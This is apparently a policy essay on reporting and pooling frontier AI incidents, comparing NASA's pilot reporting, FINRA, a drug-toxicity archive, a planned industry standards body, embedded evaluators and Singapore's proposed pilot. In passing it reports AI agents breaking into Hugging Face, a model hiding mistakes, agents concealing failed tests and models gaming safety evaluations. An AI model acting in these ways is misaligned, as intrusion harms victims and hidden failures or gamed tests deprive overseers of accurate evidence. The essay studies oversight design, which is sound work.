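*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of the year's incidents from researchers, victims, government testers and the developers' own announcements. Laws that already required incident reports had contributed very little. The brief makes three main complaints: the state laws set their reporting threshold too high, the EU does not require independent investigations of incidents, and no authority has to make sure that other developers learn what went wrong.

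GovAI would extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to keep specified data so that investigators can examine it, and make it easier to trace an agent to the company running it. Easier tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which went at least five days without knowing who had attacked it. GovAI also wants independent investigations of the most serious cases, follow-up checks that developers have made the repairs they promised, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

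The Frontier Model Forum objects that broad reporting duties will bury serious reports under trivial ones, and the objection is partly valid here. If a law treated every one of GPT-5.6 Sol's notes about hiding mistakes as a near miss, a million summaries would produce about 20,000 reports. A single report with the 2% rate and a few examples would be far more useful, so a near-miss rule would need to let developers group similar events.

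Broad duties may also discourage developers from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company must report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to do a careless one or none at all. Today's voluntary system has a similar fault, because the developers that disclose most attract the most scrutiny. When OpenAI accepted responsibility in July, only it and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such escapes. Meta did so later, and the lack of disclosures from other developers is not evidence that their agents behaved better.

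Fear of lawsuits is harder to remove. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an IAPS paper, proposes protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. The Commission already says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a victim can still use the facts in court. Too much protection would also be unfair to victims such as Hugging Face, which could lose its right to compensation because OpenAI filed a report.

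Much of this dispute concerns near misses. The Hugging Face incident was not a near miss under the definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), because OpenAI's agents broke into a real company and left it with a breach to contain. A law could cover this kind of incident by counting an unauthorised intrusion as harm, without requiring developers to report any near misses. That change would address GovAI's strongest complaint with little risk of overwhelming officials with trivial reports. It is harder to decide whether the law should require near-miss reports too, because the warnings most useful to other developers often come from events that harmed nobody.

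### A drug-industry archive of abandoned compounds

Drug companies have pooled some evidence that regulators may never see. Before testing a drug on people, a company gives the compound to animals and records any organ damage. Its files also include results for compounds it abandoned, some because they were toxic.

Thirteen companies pooled such reports in eTOX, a project that ran from 2010 to 2016 with EU money and industry contributions. Lhasa Limited, a British non-profit, held the data as a trusted third party and could hide the chemical structures of sensitive compounds from other members. The project converted the findings into common terms, since pathologists at different companies might describe the same liver damage differently. *Legacy data sharing to improve drug safety assessment* (Sanz, Pognan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the companies contributed thousands of studies.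 The final database covered nearly 2,000 compounds.

A chemist considering a new molecule can search such a database for similar ones and see which organs they damaged in rats or dogs. The search works badly if the owner has hidden a molecule's structure, because the chemist cannot tell that the two are alike. De-identification limits ASIAS in a similar way.

The FDA has its own archive because a company must submit its animal studies before it can test a new drug on people in the United States. Since the late 2010s the agency has required most of these data in a standard electronic format. A company cannot leave out a drug just because the results are embarrassing, as an eTOX member could. But a compound that a company drops after animal tests may never reach the FDA, and the agency cannot freely share one company's confidential results with another. The FDA's archive is better for checking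 a company's claims about a drug, while eTOX let chemists learn from their competitors' failures before they had made a drug to submit.

AI developers also abandon products. If a model is dropped because it behaved badly in internal tests, its developer may have no incident to report and no reason to offer the model to AISI. Competitors, who may be about to train a similar model, would probably learn more from those tests than from many of the legally required reports.

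## Could a mixed arrangement do better than either alone?

Mixed arrangements try to combine what a firm's own engineers know, for example about an AI model it has abandoned, with an outsider's authority. ASIAS does this to an extent, since the FAA helps govern and fund a pool of airline data, and so does the nuclear industry's peer inspection, which is backed by a federal agency. Four other designs divide the work differently. NASA has run one for half a century. The other three are new or only proposed, so any judgement of them rests mostly on how they are meant to work. The table also includes FINRA, the US brokers' regulator, because three AI developers have taken it as a model.

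| Design | Who must take part | Who holds the evidence | Who can compel an answer | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | Nobody | NASA | Nobody | Mainly the FAA |
| FINRA | Nearly every US brokerage that deals with the public | FINRA | FINRA, under government supervision | Member firms |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Probably the developers |
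| Assessors inside AI developers | Only developers that agree | The developer, with access for the assessor | Nobody, beyond what the contract allows | Donors or the developer |
| Singapore's proposed pilot | Nobody | Probably the participating governments | National authorities, under their own laws | Undecided |

### Why pilots confess to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had thought their approach clearance allowed them to descend at once. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

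The FAA responded in 1975 by inviting pilots and controllers to report such events, with a promise of leniency. But many did not want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which knew aviation well and had no power to punish anyone, to receive the reports instead. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Mechanics, cabin crew and dispatchers can use it too.

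A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude can report it to NASA on a form with a detachable strip for name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the pilot to ask what happened. They then return the strip, date-stamped as proof of filing, and keep no copy, so nobody can contact the pilot with further questions. They remove other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it, but cannot order a correction.

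A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA gets two kinds of protection. FAA rules bar the agency from using the report in an enforcement case, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA may still learn of the mistake another way, such as from radar, and record a violation. But it will waive the fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent, did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot filed within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. This limited protection does little for a reckless pilot, but it has been enough to bring NASA more than two million reports.

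### What the reports can and cannot measure

The waiver also distorts the statistics. A pilot who knows that a controller saw an altitude error has a good reason to file, while a pilot who nodded off unnoticed for a minute has much less reason. If each happened 1,000 times in a year, and pilots reported half of the altitude errors and 5% of the lapses, NASA would receive 500 reports of altitude errors and 50 of lapses. An analyst who relied on the counts alone would think altitude errors were ten times as common. Trends can also mislead, because a new radar alarm or an article in a pilots' magazine can increase the number of reports without any change in the number of mistakes.

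NASA warns users of its database of pilots' reports that a count of reports gives only the minimum number of events. The pilots' accounts can explain how a mistake happened, but neither they nor the count can show how often such mistakes happen. Measuring that rate requires data that are collected whether or not anyone reports a mistake, such as the flight recordings in ASIAS.

The Potomac collision is a fair test of this design. NASA's public database held reports of close calls near the airport, but public access didn't prevent the collision, because nobody outside had the job of reading the reports and NASA had no power to move the helicopter route.

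AI developers could use a host like NASA, and a government testing institute with no enforcement role would be an obvious candidate. It would be especially valuable to copy NASA's practice of taking reports from individuals, which means an airline's lawyers do not decide what it receives. The waiver would be harder to copy. The FAA can promise not to take a pilot's licence, but an AI engineer has none and worries instead about an employer, a confidentiality agreement and perhaps a lawsuit. A legislature would have to offer protection against those. Even then, a detailed account of a strange failure in training may identify the company to anyone in the field.

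### How the Standards Authority lost its government supervisor

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a more forceful body on 14 July 2026. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a US-led organisation that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling the model in the United States.

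The White House was soon considering something similar, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent involved, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The plan then stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised President Trump against it, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, and a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration.

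Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with plans for a standards body without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information reported, from unnamed sources, that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. That launch window was still open in early December 2026, and the September accounts describe only a plan.

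*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese retelling of the same story by 李, describes the Authority's planned duties. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out promises they have already made, and accredit auditors. The founders had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. Some members of the working group thought CAISI lacked the resources to keep up and wanted to add to the tests CAISI already runs.

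For pooling, the incident rules matter most. If they required every member to report the same events in the same terms, analysts could compare developers, which the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary exchange does not guarantee. But Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the Authority's enforcement powers remain undefined. If members could ignore a reporting rule without consequence, it would do little to improve the pooled information.

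### What FINRA gets from the government

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that brokerages pay for, but its authority over them depends on US law, which generally requires firms that trade securities for the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, approves most of its rules and can review its penalties. FINRA can demand a member's records, question its staff and bar those who refuse from the industry.

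It also pools evidence. Members must report certain events within 30 days, including serious violations they discover themselves, and submit statistics on written customer complaints every quarter. An examiner can therefore see that complaints about one product are rising at several firms, when each firm on its own might have blamed a single bad salesman.

An AI developer expelled from the planned Authority could still release its next model immediately, so expulsion would hurt only if customers, insurers or governments insisted on dealing only with members. A government could apply that pressure at fairly little expense by buying AI only from developers the Authority had certified, but it would then want a say in the standards.

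Government supervision can also protect against antitrust suits. Courts have sometimes held that the SEC's close oversight of a securities practice rules out an antitrust suit over it. Without a supervisor, the Authority could not make that argument, so a rival that failed its tests could sue, as Hydrolevel did over its boiler device. The government is also needed for discipline. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

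Even so, FINRA does not guarantee good pooling. In 2009 a committee of its board investigated how its examiners had missed the fraud at Stanford Financial, which sold worthless certificates of deposit. FINRA had received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 and had the power to demand more evidence. But its staff were slow to pursue the warnings, partly because they read FINRA's jurisdiction too narrowly and doubted that the certificates counted as securities.

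### The argument over self-regulation

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, formerly of Meta, criticised it too. Some in the industry fear that the Authority would become a barrier to entry, and that developers of open models would have little part in writing the rules. Meta and many of these developers would probably escape the first round of assessments, but the standards could apply to them later if their models crossed a threshold that the Authority itself would set. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that such bodies solve the problem at all, since companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation.

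The strongest argument for the plan is that most people who can test these models well work in the industry, and that the government had the chance to act and did not. According to 李, the White House had told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before it went further. A private body could write incident categories and train auditors now, and a later law could make the categories and audits compulsory.

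That seems right about the categories but much less so about the verdicts. The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose three writers include former technology officials from the National Security Agency and the US standards institute, calls a FINRA-style body reasonable if it reports to the SEC. The founders have had to drop that condition. The writers also compare developers that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. They would let developers pay for shared testing equipment but would not let industry money fund the work of defining "safe".

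FINRA reduces the same conflict by giving public governors more seats than industry governors. Outsiders would be hard to find for the Authority because the field is small. The science advisers reportedly under discussion included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, though the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. If Barnes took the post, METR's founder would be advising a body that decides which auditors qualify.

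Another weakness is that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft belong to the Forum but are not among the Authority's founders. Unless they join, the Authority may learn less about shared faults with three members and stricter rules than the Forum does with six members and looser ones.

### What an assessor sees from inside

Since October 2026, six METR employees have worked in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). An assessor with this access can watch a model change during training and talk to the engineers, so an outsider can learn of a failure that has not become a reportable incident. Embedding assessors is probably the most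 promising way to get test results for models that never reach the market.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei had compared the idea to the supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank examiner works for a public agency that supervises many banks. In its horizontal reviews, the US Federal Reserve examines the same practice at several banks and tells each one where it falls short of its peers. Banks also cannot send their examiners away, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them.

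Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the people it assesses and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The last point is the strongest, and better conduct by either side would not fix it. The criticism of METR's independence needs some qualification, since METR disclosed the social ties itself and has criticized Anthropic in later publications.

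Funding is a further difficulty. METR has relied on donations, and in its earlier evaluations it accepted free model access and computing credits from developers but no fees. Accenture, a consulting firm that will also place evaluators inside Anthropic, is paid by Anthropic. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic, when announcing the arrangement, said pooled or government funding would be better. There are still no standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it. Unlike METR, Accenture helps businesses and governments use AI, so it hears about failures after release.

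### Can a lesson travel from one developer to another?

Suppose a METR researcher at Anthropic notices that a change in training has made agents hide failed tests, and a colleague at OpenAI has seen two odd cases that look similar. If they shared what they had seen, each would know of three cases.

METR's own rules make that conversation difficult. Under the confidentiality measures it described in February 2026 (METR, 2026), only the researchers on a given evaluation can see an unreleased model's outputs. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among people who know which model it is, and to its maker as the "playful-panda lab". Staff may not comment on a developer on the basis of private information. METR wrote these rules before its staff moved into Anthropic and may have changed them since, but developers would be unlikely to give an assessor access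 without similar rules.

Strict silos leave an assessor that works inside five companies in the same position as the companies themselves, because it cannot combine their cases. In the earlier example, each firm should expect to meet the fault once. Two assessors who cannot talk to each other have about a 15% chance that at least one of them reaches three cases. If they combine their cases, the expected number is two and the chance of reaching three rises to 32%. Combining cases from all five firms would raise it to 88%.

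Some knowledge still passes from one developer to another. METR shares its methods, tasks and software more widely among its staff and publishes much of this work. A researcher who has learned at one developer that agents hide failed tests can design a general test for that behavior, and a colleague can run it at the next developer without knowing why it exists. Researchers will also look harder for a failure they have seen before, whatever the contract says.

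Publication is the other route. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) confirms that METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first publication about its work there since the October announcement, examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details might help its rivals move faster.

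Evidence about research speed is unusually sensitive because a rival could use nearly all of it to catch up. A description of how agents hide failed tests should be less sensitive. But when a new training method causes a failure, a rival can't learn how to avoid the failure without learning something about the method. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on them.

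A contract could do better by letting the assessor warn other developers with a description of the behaviour and a test for it, but no information about how the model was trained. Lhasa similarly let members share data on an animal's liver damage without revealing the compound that caused it. Removing the developer's name would do little to hide its identity, because if OpenAI's managers know that METR also works at Anthropic, they will have few candidates for the "other developer" in a warning.

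METR's pilot in early 2026 came closer to pooling than the embedded work has so far. Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for one joint exercise. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The companies knew from the start that METR would study them together, which is probably easier to accept than an assessor who passes information from one company to another. A regular joint exercise would resemble the Federal Reserve's horizontal reviews, though any of the four could decline the next one.

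Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic objection to relying on assessors' judgement. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may have learned to do well on the available tests. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on what the figures mean. Until AI researchers agree on how to interpret their own measurements, they need to see and debate the evidence, and an assessor's private verdict is a poor substitute. This argument has force even if every assessor is honest, and is well paid by someone other than the company being assessed.

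### Singapore's proposal for an international pilot

All these American arrangements leave out the people abroad who use the models. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, raised this on 28 October 2026 at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he said that knowledge about the models' safety comes from their developers, although businesses and governments that use them also run into serious failures and near misses. Many of those events would not trigger any existing duty to report.

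Wong suggested that interested countries begin by agreeing on common incident categories and on what information to share. They would then work out how to collect and exchange it securely, and see what went wrong before considering anything larger. Small groups of countries from different regions would take the lead and build on existing schemes.

Including users is the best part of the proposal, because a pool that took reports from victims would not depend on developers to notice and admit their own failures. Hugging Face, for example, detected the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did.

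Wong took aviation as his model, but international aviation operates under a treaty. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944 and its annexes, the country where an airliner crashes is responsible for the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can take part. Wong's pilot programme would be voluntary and would give no country a right to question a foreign developer. Governments could contribute only what their own laws let them collect and share. California's law, for example, does not list foreign governments among those that may receive its incident reports.

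An AI incident also has no obvious location. An American developer's agent might break into a French company through a server in Singapore, and all three governments might report it. If they removed the names to protect the companies, an analyst could count one event as three and see a pattern that did not exist. Common categories would not prevent this, so the pilot project would need either a shared reference number for each incident or a trusted host that sees the names before anyone removes them, as NASA does with reports from aircraft pilots.
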